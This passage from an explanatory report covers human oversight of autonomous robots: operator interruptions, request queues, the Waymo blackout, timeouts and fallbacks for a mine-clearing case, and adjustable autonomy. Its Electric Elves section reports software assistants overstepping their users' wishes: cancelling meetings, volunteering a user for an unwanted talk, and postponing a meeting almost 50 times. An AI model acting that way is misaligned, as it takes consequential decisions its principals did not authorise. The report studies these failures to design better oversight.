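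Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect, nor did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Studies disagree on whether a second searcher helps. The finding about waiting matters for the mine lane because a designer might easily think of adding a three-second delay to the "harmless" button.

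Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, extra images that contain a known target. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the real images contained a T. Each student searched 250 real images with 50 extra ones added, and 250 without them. After each extra image, the program told the student whether it had contained a T. About half the students saw the extra images in one block, and half of those images contained a T. The other students saw the extra images scattered among the real ones, and every extra image contained a T. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the real targets and made them about a quarter of a second slower to decide that an image contained no target.

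In a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the probes matched the target. Probes with one letter did little to help with a different letter. Pictures of one type of mine might therefore do little to help operators recognize another type, and they would not help with a new design.

Some countries already require something similar at airports, where a system inserts images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags. At Becker and colleagues' rate of one probe for every five real images, probes would add 0.4 to the penalty for each real question in the invented case. At a mine rate of 1%, the probes are worthwhile if they reduce the operator's miss rate by more than four percentage points. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method also caused more false alarms. This is a serious drawback in a hospital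 but a smaller one in the mine lane, where a false alarm does far less harm than a missed mine.

The case for using probes with trained staff is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people check each scan. Probes also take time from an operator who may already be overloaded, so a mine-clearing team might use them only in quiet periods. The system must keep every fake mine off the map.

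### Four ways to interrupt

The interface researcher Daniel McFarlane distinguished four ways for a machine to interrupt a person. For the mine lane, they would work like this:

- **Immediate:** the request takes over the operator's screen as soon as the robot sends it.
- **Negotiated:** a notice appears, and the operator decides when to open the request.
- **Mediated:** a program decides when to present the request, or to whom.
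- **Scheduled:** requests appear at set times, for example every ten minutes.

An immediate request is hard to overlook, but it does the most harm to the operator's primary task. In the invented case, marking the object carries a penalty of 7, so interrupting someone is worthwhile only if the interruption carries a smaller one. Interrupting an operator who is guiding a landing craft past a wreck probably carries a larger one.

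Negotiation protects the primary task, and it is roughly what the drone pilots did when they chose when to look at the gauges. Their navigation hardly suffered in any of the groups, but they responded slowly to alerts they distrusted. If operators may put requests off, some requests will wait too long, so this method needs the time display and the reminder.

Scheduled requests let the operator prepare. If the robot can find an object at any moment and the operator checks every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes. This carries a penalty of 2.5, half the benefit of asking about the object with a 0.3 chance of being a mine. If the operator checks every 20 minutes, the average penalty equals the benefit. The interval between checks also has to be shorter than the timeout, or some requests will expire before the operator can see them.

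Genua and colleagues' program is a mediator because it chooses who receives each request. It improved on random choice, and people solved about 1.4 Sudoku puzzles a minute either way. The experiment had no condition without requests, so how much the requests slowed the work cannot be determined from this experiment. The program estimated workload from the time each person had already spent on the robot's problems. It had no data on whether someone was in the middle of a puzzle when the next request arrived.

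### Getting a request noticed and acknowledged

When the operator's eyes are on the primary task, the system can use sound or touch. *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks* describes another simulated tank, in which a program recognized targets and signalled them to the gunner through touch, sometimes with a visual cue. The cues helped with gunnery, the primary task, which freed attention for the robot and communication tasks, and participants did better at both. The experiment therefore supports giving a busy operator more help with the primary task, and only indirectly supports using a vibrating wristband for robot requests.

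A wristband also can't show what the object looks like, and operators may come to ignore it as they would any other alert. A robot can reasonably start with a notice on the screen and add sound or vibration only if the operator doesn't open the notice. Routine questions then interrupt less, but there is a short delay when the operator overlooks one.

A harsher alert can backfire. According to *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, many pilots respond to an aggressive alarm by looking for a way to silence it instead of working out what it means. If the button that silences a robot's alert also counts as an answer, a startled operator could mark a mine as safe just to stop the noise.

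Acknowledging a request should therefore be separate from answering it. The operator presses "seen" to stop the sound, but the request stays open, the timeout keeps running, and the robot still may not pass the object. This adds a press to each request, unless the system treats opening the picture as an acknowledgement. These experiments did not test such a button, so the argument for it is practical. The button lets the system record when it delivered a request, when the operator opened it and when the answer came, which helps to distinguish causes of missed requests that look the same to the robot.

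| What the record shows | Likely cause | Possible repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered but never opened, during heavy work | Not noticed | Add sound or touch | Interrupts the primary task |
| Opened late, with little time left | Put off | Show the time left and what happens next | Takes up space on the screen |
| Opened in time, then left without an answer | Put off or forgotten | Keep it visible and send one reminder | Adds another alert |
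| Opened more and more slowly after a run of harmless objects | Dismissed | Send fewer needless questions | Robots settle more cases alone |

A single unopened request in the record is hard to interpret, because the operator may not have heard the sound or may have heard it and expected another rock. Asking the operator after the mission could settle some cases, if they remember. Patterns over many requests are more reliable. If operators miss requests mainly during radio calls, the cause is probably attention, but if they miss them mainly after many requests in a row about rocks, it is more likely distrust.

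### Estimating how busy the operator is

A mediator would work better if it could tell when the operator is free. Joyner reviews the usual ways to measure workload, including questionnaires, which are easy to use. Her students rated driving the robot at almost twice the workload of gunnery alone, but they filled in the forms after each run because asking during it would have disrupted their performance. Questionnaires can therefore help compare two designs before a mission, but they can't help a mediator decide whether to send a request at a given moment.

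Another way to estimate how busy people are is to measure how well they do a less important task, which is assumed to get whatever attention the main task leaves over. Older versions had people tap at a steady rate or call out random numbers, which disrupted their work. It is better to use a task that is already part of the job, such as opening routine requests in the mine lane. If the time an operator takes to open them rises from five seconds to 30, the operator is probably busier than before. The delay could also mean that the operator has stopped trusting the robots. Holding back requests is the right response when the operator is busy, but it would only hide a loss of trust.

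Sensors on the body could measure more directly whether an operator noticed an alert. The brain produces an electrical response called the P300 about a third of a second after a notable sound, and the response is weaker when the person misses the sound. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, researchers used 32 electrodes to record the brain activity of 13 pilots in a moving flight simulator and tried to classify each alarm as heard or missed. If this worked reliably, a system could repeat a missed alert within a second or two.

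Live monitoring of operators' brain responses to sounds is not ready for a working control room. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* explains that the brain's response to one sound is faint compared with its other electrical activity, which makes live detection difficult outside the laboratory. The paper describes the method as more promising for testing alarm designs afterwards. Operators would also have to wear electrodes, and Joyner rejected physiological measures for her experiment because such devices can interfere with the work.

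Simple signs of activity are easier to use. The system can detect that the operator is transmitting on the radio or typing, and hold a routine question until they stop. It can infer much less from a lack of activity, since someone who has not touched the controls for a minute may be free, studying a chart or away from the desk. If the system wrongly judges the operator to be busy, the robot waits when the operator could have answered. The delay should therefore have a short limit, and the timeout should start when the robot first needs the answer, so that holding the question can't extend the robot's wait indefinitely.

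## Matching requests to the operators available

While a program holds back a question until the operator is free, other robots may send theirs. Suppose one operator looks after twenty robots, each robot asks three questions an hour, and an answer takes 45 seconds on average. Answering all 60 questions takes 60 × 45 = 2,700 seconds, or 75% of every hour. Although the operator is free for the remaining quarter, the average robot would wait 135 seconds before the operator started on its question.

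### How long the robots wait

Robots come across doubtful objects at irregular times. Three questions may arrive within one minute and none in the next five, and the operator can't use the idle minutes to work ahead. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, the mean wait is the ratio of the operator's busy time to free time, multiplied by the mean time per answer. For the twenty robots, that is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 × 45 = 135 seconds.

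| Requests an hour | Operator's time taken up | Mean wait before the operator starts | Cost of asking, including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds | 2.75 |
| 60 | 75% | 135 seconds | 3.5 |
| 72 | 90% | 405 seconds | 5.75 |
| 76 | 95% | 855 seconds | 9.5 |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The last column adds the invented penalty of 2 for the operator's time to 0.5 for each minute until the robot has its answer. For the object with a 0.3 chance of being a mine, the penalty for marking it without asking is 7, so asking is worthwhile at 72 requests an hour but not at 76, when the wait is more than twice as long.

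The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most answers are short and a few are long, and that one operator answers them in the order they arrive. If every answer took exactly 45 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long.

The model also assumes that robots keep sending requests at the same rate no matter how many are waiting. This suits the mine lane, where a waiting robot searches other areas and may find a second object. If robots instead stop while they wait, they can't find anything new, so requests slow down as the queue grows. Twenty robots that stop, each asking three times per hour of searching, would wait about 70 seconds on average. At four times per hour, the simple model's queue would grow without limit, but about three of these twenty robots would be idle at any moment.

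These calculations assume the operator has no primary task. If other work takes a fifth of the operator's time, spread evenly over the hour, each answer in effect takes 56 seconds instead of 45. At 60 requests an hour, the mean wait then rises from a little over two minutes to about 14. If other work takes a quarter of the time, the operator can't keep up. Switching between tasks also adds time. If the operator needs 15 seconds to put a chart aside and turn to the robot's picture, each request takes a full minute, and 60 requests fill the hour.

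The operator's other work also comes in blocks, which cause delays that an average over the whole shift doesn't show. About five requests pile up during a five-minute radio call. Afterwards the operator can answer 80 an hour while 60 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour and takes about 15 minutes to clear.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

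Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals failed as early as noon, but for the first few hours the cars crossed the junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at the junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

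The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when they could not proceed without outside help, according to the filing. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark signals, since some resulted from congestion or other drivers' behaviour. It has not published the number of confirmation requests or how long it took to answer them, so outsiders cannot fit a queue model to that evening.

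Some later accounts confuse the figures or the cause. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but that is roughly the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stoppage to a loss of 5G service. In its filing, Waymo attributes it to the volume of requests and does not mention a loss of service. The network may still have failed in places, but over 7,000 successful crossings and a surge of requests that reached the staff fit Waymo's explanation better.

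The delays did harm beyond the traffic jams. SFCTA reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 described at least three Waymo cars that had hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff who tried to report the problem had to wait in a separate queue. The emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie recounts then phoning Waymo's chief executive and asking him to get the cars off the road. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline as well. An emergency line should have its own staff, because an event that causes a surge in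 robots' requests also makes more people call.

### What the critics wanted and what Waymo changed

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

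In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. He calls this speculation, though he has seen the same weakness elsewhere in the industry. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind a waiting car may need help too, so the backlog can create new requests, which undermines the queue model's assumption that requests are independent.

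Koopman's criticism of the timing is hard to dismiss, but the decision was more complicated than it looks in hindsight. The cars had coped with dark traffic signals for about five hours. Waymo's managers told the hearing that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic and that Waymo had wanted passengers to finish their trips. The clearest warning was probably the rise in requests at about 5 pm, almost an hour before Waymo suspended the service.

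Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives all the cars there the same information. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, explained at the hearing that cars would then not need to ask about dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also introduced a triage system and given hotline staff more training. None of these accounts includes a measured reduction in requests or delays.

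In May 2026, CPUC asked Waymo for more information about passenger safety during major disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion in August, after Waymo described its response teams, disruption measures and communication with riders. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. CPUC's staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because another state agency is responsible for whether the cars drive safely.

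### Why average load is a poor guide to staffing

One power failure in San Francisco made hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing on the same evening. A storm that stirs up silt could do this to robots in a mine lane. If all twenty robots lose sight of the objects in front of them and ask at once, the operator needs 15 minutes to answer them all. The average robot waits about seven minutes for its turn, and the last waits more than 14. If no other requests arrive that hour, the operator is busy for only 25% of it, so a staffing plan based on average load would show plenty of spare capacity.

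A larger pool of operators copes better with random variation. If two operators share one queue from forty robots, each is still busy 75% of the time, but the mean wait drops from 135 seconds to about 58 because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. In a pool of 70 operators who are busy 90% of the time, the mean wait would be about two seconds. But a rise of just over 11% in requests would overload this pool, even though it would look well staffed on ordinary days.

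A team should also ask how many robots a single event could leave unable to identify objects, and how long those robots can safely wait for an answer. The mine-clearing team would need five operators to answer twenty simultaneous requests within three minutes. Keeping all five on standby for a storm would hardly be practical, but the team could train people with other duties to help at short notice, as long as the storm doesn't make those duties urgent too.

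Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, published alongside Interiano's, says that if one control centre has an outage, its work moves to another. This protects against a loss of staff but adds no agents when requests surge everywhere. The letter also says that each request goes only to an agent certified for that type of request. Certification should reduce mistakes, but if most requests suddenly concern dark signals, agents without that certificate can't help.

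### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000. That is one agent for about 43 cars, although some cars are always parked or charging, and agents also handle simple jobs such as checking whether a cabin is clean. The letter gives examples of nine-hour shifts, so keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock, with two days off a week each, would take about 260 people. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* puts the fleet at over 3,800 in September 2026 but wrongly gives the February figure as the total number of agents. If 70 were still on duty, each would cover about 54 cars.

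Judging whether staffing is adequate requires knowing the rate of requests and the time each one takes, as well as these ratios. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratio and, at the March hearing, declined to say when it would increase its capacity. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company had at first refused to say how many cars stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets. It published the count of stops three weeks later.

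The total number of requests matters for staffing because the share that cars resolve themselves can change. Waymo argues that the raw number is not meaningful, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to using the number to measure how well the cars drive. At dark signals, however, the cars waited for an answer, according to Waymo's filing. A company that staffs for the few requests that normally reach a person can run short when cars stop resolving the rest.

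A regulator could ask for more informative figures: how long the slowest 1% of answers took each month, the largest number of requests open at once, and the results of a drill in which many vehicles request help at the same time. A company could report these without revealing how its software works.

### Changing the order and sharing the work

Answering urgent requests first shortens their wait and lengthens the wait for routine ones, while the total work stays the same. Suppose a quarter of the 72 requests an hour are urgent. If the operator always takes those next, the mean wait for urgent requests falls from 405 seconds to about 52, and the mean wait for routine requests rises to about 523. The average over all requests stays at 405.

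Urgency should depend on the harm done by delay, which can differ from the danger of the object. A robot blocking the only lane may need an answer sooner than one that has found a likely mine, even if the object in the lane is probably scrap, because the robot near the mine can often wait at a distance or mark it. In San Francisco, freeing one particular car might have released several behind it, but a list of requests in order of arrival would not show this. Smith suggests that a company may struggle to free the right car first if its system treats each car separately.

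A steady supply of urgent requests could keep some routine ones waiting indefinitely, so the system also needs to limit how long urgent requests can delay routine ones. It can do this by raising a request's priority as it ages.

Sending requests to different people can reduce the average wait. Choosing who received each request helped the pairs in Genua and colleagues' study solve more problems in time. The local helpers did better than the remote ones, but sending every request to the faster person works only when demand is low.

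Suppose, in line with the researchers' assumptions, that a local operator takes 30 seconds per answer and a remote one takes 65. At 60 requests an hour, the average time from question to answer is 91 seconds if the requests are split evenly and 60 seconds if they all go to the local operator. At 110 requests an hour, sending them all to the local operator raises the average to six minutes, and passing 30 an hour to the remote operator cuts it to about 104 seconds. The share of requests sent to each operator should therefore change with the load.

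Local helpers may have more important work to do. During the blackout, city responders moved some of the stalled cars, and the head of the emergency department complained that responders had become "a default roadside assistance". At the hearing, Waymo and the supervisors discussed using partners such as the delivery company DoorDash instead.

### Keeping robots out of a long queue

A robot can also decline to join a queue. In the invented case, asking about the 0.3 object saves 5 compared with marking it, enough to offset ten minutes of delay. At 45 seconds per answer, a robot weighing only its own saving and delay would join if no more than 12 requests were already open.

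This would still make the queue too long, because each robot that joins also delays the ones that come after it. At 72 requests an hour, with every object like the one in the invented case, the standard formulas give these savings compared with marking every object without asking:

| Rule for joining the queue | Saving per hour |
|---|---|
| Always join | 90 |
| Join if 12 or fewer requests are open | 203 |
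| Join if four or fewer requests are open | 249 |

Under the strictest of these rules, about one robot in eight finds the queue full and marks its object instead. The figures assume that the operator never makes a mistake and that the robot can always mark the object and go round it. In KAoS, the team could write this rule as a policy that waives the duty to ask when five requests are open. The ban on driving past an uncleared object has to stay in force, because otherwise a robot would be allowed to pass a mine whenever the queue was full.

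A company can also reduce the number of robots at work. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. Withdrawing five of the twenty mine-lane robots would reduce the mean wait from 135 seconds to about 58, but it would also remove a quarter of the search capacity. The team has to withdraw robots while they can still leave, because some of Waymo's cars were already stuck by the time it suspended its service.

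### One answer for many robots

Waymo's regional blackout marking goes further than managing the queue, because one person's decision can replace hundreds of separate requests. This works when the robots are all missing the same information. A car that has received notice of the power cut no longer needs an operator to explain why the signal is dark. It still has to check for cross traffic at its own junction, and its usual rule may not apply everywhere. Waymo mentions that police had to direct traffic at some intersections that evening, so a car that encounters an officer may still need to request help.

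In the mine lane, suppose a storm uncovers twenty identical canisters, and there is a 0.3 chance that this type of canister is a mine. Asking about each canister separately means a loss of 40 in operator time, compared with 2 for one shared question. If operators call 1% of mines harmless, the expected loss from missed mines is 60 either way. But a mistaken shared answer would clear all twenty mines, while one "harmless" among nineteen separate answers of "mine" would probably stand out.

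The team can spend some of the saved time on a second opinion. If a second operator checks the shared answer independently and also misses 1% of mines, the expected loss falls from 60 to 0.6, for an extra cost of at most 2.

The greater danger is that one of the canisters is something else and nobody looks at it, because the shared answer already covers it. The answer should therefore apply only to a stated type of object, within a marked area and for a limited time. Each robot should check that its own object matches before relying on the answer, and ask separately if the match is doubtful.

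### Asking less when the operators are busy

Like any delay, a long queue in principle narrows the range in which asking is the cheapest choice. At 72 requests an hour, the range shrinks from 0.002–0.8 to 0.00575–0.425.

Lowering the upper limit is fairly safe. The robot marks more objects without asking and takes more detours, but it doesn't treat any more mines as harmless. Lowering the limit is less safe if the markings close the only lane, or if going around an object takes the robot into a more dangerous area.

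Raising the lower limit under load is unsafe. The robot would drive past objects with up to a 0.575% chance of being a mine because the operator was busy. The calculation that appears to justify this assumes that the scores are still accurate. A surge of questions often means that conditions have changed, such as the water becoming murky, and the classifier may then be giving some mines low scores. Every robot in the fleet would be relying more on its scores just when they had become less reliable. The mine-lane rule already forbids anyone to raise this limit at run time, and it should also apply to a program that measures the queue.

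An object is no more likely to be harmless because the operator is busy. Knowing about a blackout, however, helps a car interpret a dark traffic signal, so Waymo has a sound reason to let its cars ask for help less often during one. In the mine lane, a robot could also ask less often after a diver's report about the area, if the report lowers the chance that the object is a mine. If the only problem is a long queue, the robot can send a routine request about an object just above the lower limit and search elsewhere while it waits.

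## Setting the timeout and the fallback

While a robot searches elsewhere, its request can stay open for minutes or for the rest of the mission. Under the mine-lane rule, the robot marks the object as a mine if no answer comes within a fixed number of minutes. The team has to choose the fallback before it can calculate the timeout, because the value of an answer depends on how much it improves on what the robot would do without one.

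### What a robot can do without an answer

The penalties in the table are for the object with a 0.3 chance of being a mine.

| Fallback | Expected penalty | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe hold | 0.5 a minute, without limit | The robot has stopped out of everyone's way | It blocks a lane, a junction or an ambulance |
| Conservative label | 7 | There is a way round the object | The mark closes the last route |
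| Leave and return later | The extra travel, plus any delay to the search | There is other ground to search | The landing may begin before the robot gets back |
| Ask someone else | 2, plus the wait | That person is free and trained | The same event has overloaded everyone |
| Extend the wait | 0.5 a minute | Something suggests that an answer is coming | One extension leads to another |
| Act on the likeliest label | 300 | Both possible mistakes are cheap and reversible | One mistake is far worse than the other |

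Once a robot has been stopped for 14 minutes, the delay is as bad as marking the object would have been. A stopped robot can also be a hazard, as the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions were. Self-driving companies evidently expect some vehicles to stop in bad places. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, published with Interiano's, describes a tool for a car stuck in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a badly placed car at up to 10 mph, so that nobody has to go out and move it. A mine-clearing robot should find a spot outside the lane before it sends its question, in case no answer comes.

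The penalty of 7 for marking the object is too low if earlier marks have left only one gap in the lane, because one more mark would then make the whole lane unusable. The team also has to check which label is safer. If every marked object were automatically blown up, labeling a wreck as a mine could kill a diver.

Leaving the object lets the robot do useful work in the meantime. But the object stays uncleared, so the ban on passing it has to apply to the other robots too. Someone must keep a list of these objects, and any object still on it when the landing begins has to count as a mine. The robot also has to find the same object again, which may be hard after a storm has moved the silt.

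Acting on the most likely label is the worst choice here, because that label is "harmless". A guess is reasonable when little depends on it, for example when the robot can't tell a rock from a crate and will steer around either. The policies also have to specify which person or program may authorize a guess.

### How long to wait

A robot that has asked and not yet received an answer should keep waiting as long as the chance of an answer in the next moment, times the value of that answer, exceeds the loss from waiting for that moment.

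For simplicity, we assume the robot acts on one answer without seeking a second opinion. In the invented case, with an operator who calls 1% of mines harmless, acting on the answer has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3. Marking the object has a penalty of 7, so an answer reduces the expected penalty by 4. The penalty of 2 for the operator's time doesn't count here, because the robot has already sent the request. Waiting adds a penalty of 0.5 a minute, so the robot should wait as long as the rate at which it can expect an answer is above 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 a minute.

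If the operator notices every request and answers at a steady rate of one a minute, the robot should wait indefinitely. The value of waiting is 4 a minute at the start and still 4 a minute after an hour of silence, because the silence doesn't change the chance of an answer in the next minute. If the rate were one answer every ten minutes, the value would be 0.4 a minute, and the robot shouldn't wait at all.

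In practice, a robot can learn from an operator's silence because operators miss some requests. Suppose the operator notices 80% of requests and answers those at a rate of one a minute, but never sees the other 20%. The longer the robot waits without an answer, the more likely it is that the operator didn't see its request.

| Minutes of silence | Chance that the request is unseen | Expected answers per minute | Value of waiting, per minute |
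|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 3.3 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.1 |

After *t* minutes, a share 0.8e^(−t) of all requests has been noticed but not answered, and a share 0.2 is unseen. The rate of answers among open requests is therefore 0.8e^(−t) ÷ (0.8e^(−t) + 0.2). This equals 0.125 when e^t = 28, so the timeout is the natural logarithm of 28, or about 3.3 minutes. By then the operator has answered 77% of all requests, and only about 3% more would ever get an answer.

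The next table adds up the whole expected penalty, including the 2 for asking, for different timeouts. Marking the object without asking costs 7.

| Timeout | Requests answered | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 51% | 7.3 |
| 2 minutes | 69% | 6.8 |
| 3.3 minutes | 77% | 6.6 |
| 5 minutes | 79% | 6.7 |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 7.2 |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 9.2 |

A timeout of two or five minutes would work almost as well as the best one. But with a timeout shorter than about a minute and a half or longer than about eight minutes, the robot would do better not to ask at all. Even the best timeout saves only about 0.4, because in one request out of five the robot waits the full time and gets no answer. Passing the question to an equally responsive deputy when the timeout expires saves the same 0.4.

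The general formula, for a share *s* of requests noticed, a rate *r* of answers to those, a value *V* for an answer and a waiting cost *c*, is

timeout = (1/r) × ln[s(rV − c) ÷ ((1 − s)c)].

Because of the logarithm, errors in the estimates change the timeout only moderately. They matter more for whether the robot should have asked.

| Change to the invented case | Best timeout | Saving compared with marking at once |
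|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 minutes | 0.4 |
| 40% of requests unseen | 2.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| Answers half as fast | 5.0 minutes | −0.3 |
| Waiting costs 2 a minute | 1.4 minutes | −1.4 |
| Waiting costs 0.05 a minute | 5.8 minutes | 1.1 |

The last row roughly corresponds to a robot that can search elsewhere while it waits for an answer. Giving the robot something else to do improves the result far more than fine-tuning the timeout.

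These calculations need a record of how long each answer takes, not just an average. Waymo's letter gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", which doesn't show how many requests take minutes. In the invented case, the answers that arrive before the timeout take 53 seconds on average, and a team that recorded only those would not learn that the operator never saw a fifth of its requests. The team also has to count unanswered requests and let some of them run well past the timeout during exercises.

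The moment-by-moment test also assumes that the chance of an answer only falls. If the operator is on the radio, the chance may be close to zero for several minutes and then jump when the call ends. A robot that looked only at the next moment would give up at once, so it has to compare whole plans, such as waiting out the call or giving up now. The penalty for waiting through a three-minute call is 1.5, and the request is then worth about 2.4 to the robot, so it should wait. For a five-minute call the penalty is 2.5, slightly more than the request is worth, so it should give up.

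### Planning the whole sequence

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked out how to make that comparison. *Adjustable autonomy* means that software hands decisions to people, or takes them back, as the situation changes. Earlier systems mostly made one choice, either to decide alone or to hand over the decision and wait. Scerri and colleagues replaced that choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that can include asking someone, getting more time, asking again and finally deciding.

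A strategy can be written as a string of letters. H(5)A means that the software asks a human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself if no one answers. D stands for a change to the team's arrangements that allows more time for a decision, such as postponing a meeting. The mine-lane rule is an H(3.3)A strategy whose last step is always the same decision. A robot team could add a D by searching the far end of the lane first, so that the doubtful object doesn't delay anyone until later.

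The expected utility of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each is to respond by a given time, what the delay costs, and what it costs to buy time. For a strategy that asks a person and takes the decision back at time *T*, it is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q_A(T) − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time *T*. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the person's decision and the software's, and W is the accumulated penalty for waiting. In the invented case, Q_H is −3, Q_A is −7 and W grows by 0.5 a minute. With a timeout of 3.3 minutes, the decisions contribute 0.771 × (−3) + 0.229 × (−7) = −3.9, and waiting contributes −0.7. Including the penalty of 2 for asking, the total loss is 6.6, as shown in the table of timeouts.

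Scerri and colleagues prove that the software should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. It follows that if responses come at a constant rate and the waiting cost doesn't accelerate, software that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the person indefinitely. If the cost does accelerate, the software needs a timeout even when the person notices every request. For example, if the waiting cost of 0.5 a minute in the mine lane doubled every five minutes, after 15 minutes it would reach 4 a minute, which is what waiting is worth.

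A postponement is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes. In the plotted example, it helps most when the chance of a response is moderate, because a person who hardly ever responds won't use the extra time and one who responds quickly doesn't need it. No single strategy or number of postponements is best for every setting.

To see how often longer plans help, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers, with a penalty for waiting that rose exponentially. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the penalty rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When it rose fast, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance and then decide.

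### Electric Elves

The theory grew out of failures in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped find speakers for research meetings. Before a meeting, Friday had to decide whether its user would arrive on time. The user usually knew this better than Friday did, but might be away from the desk.

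In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user and when to act alone. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room with no word from the missing person. The developers then added a five-minute timeout, after which Friday decided for itself, but this caused other failures. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the timeout forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user, Tambe, for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director, which Scerri and colleagues attributed to over-generalizing from its examples.

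The same five-minute timeout applied to situations with very different response times. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If answers arrive at a steady rate, as the researchers assume in their model, 63% of workstation users answer within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld users do. For handheld users, then, the timeout was almost the same as not asking. The fallback was also wrong, because Friday made a decision it was bad at when it could have postponed the meeting.

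The developers replaced the learned rules with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the situations a program can face, its possible actions, and the chances of what follows each one. A standard algorithm finds the action with the best expected total score in each situation. Friday's model had 2,800 situations for each meeting, based on the time, the user's location and earlier postponements. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty. The penalty for postponing a meeting grew each time, and the model did not allow a fourth postponement.

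The users also wanted some control over Friday. They could forbid or require an action in stated circumstances. Some, for instance, forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime. The planner looked ahead, so it also avoided actions that might lead to a forbidden situation. Together, the users' ten constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version the researchers tested. A prohibition took precedence over a conflicting requirement. A mine-clearing team could likewise let a planner choose the timeout and the fallback while fixed policies rule out unacceptable choices.

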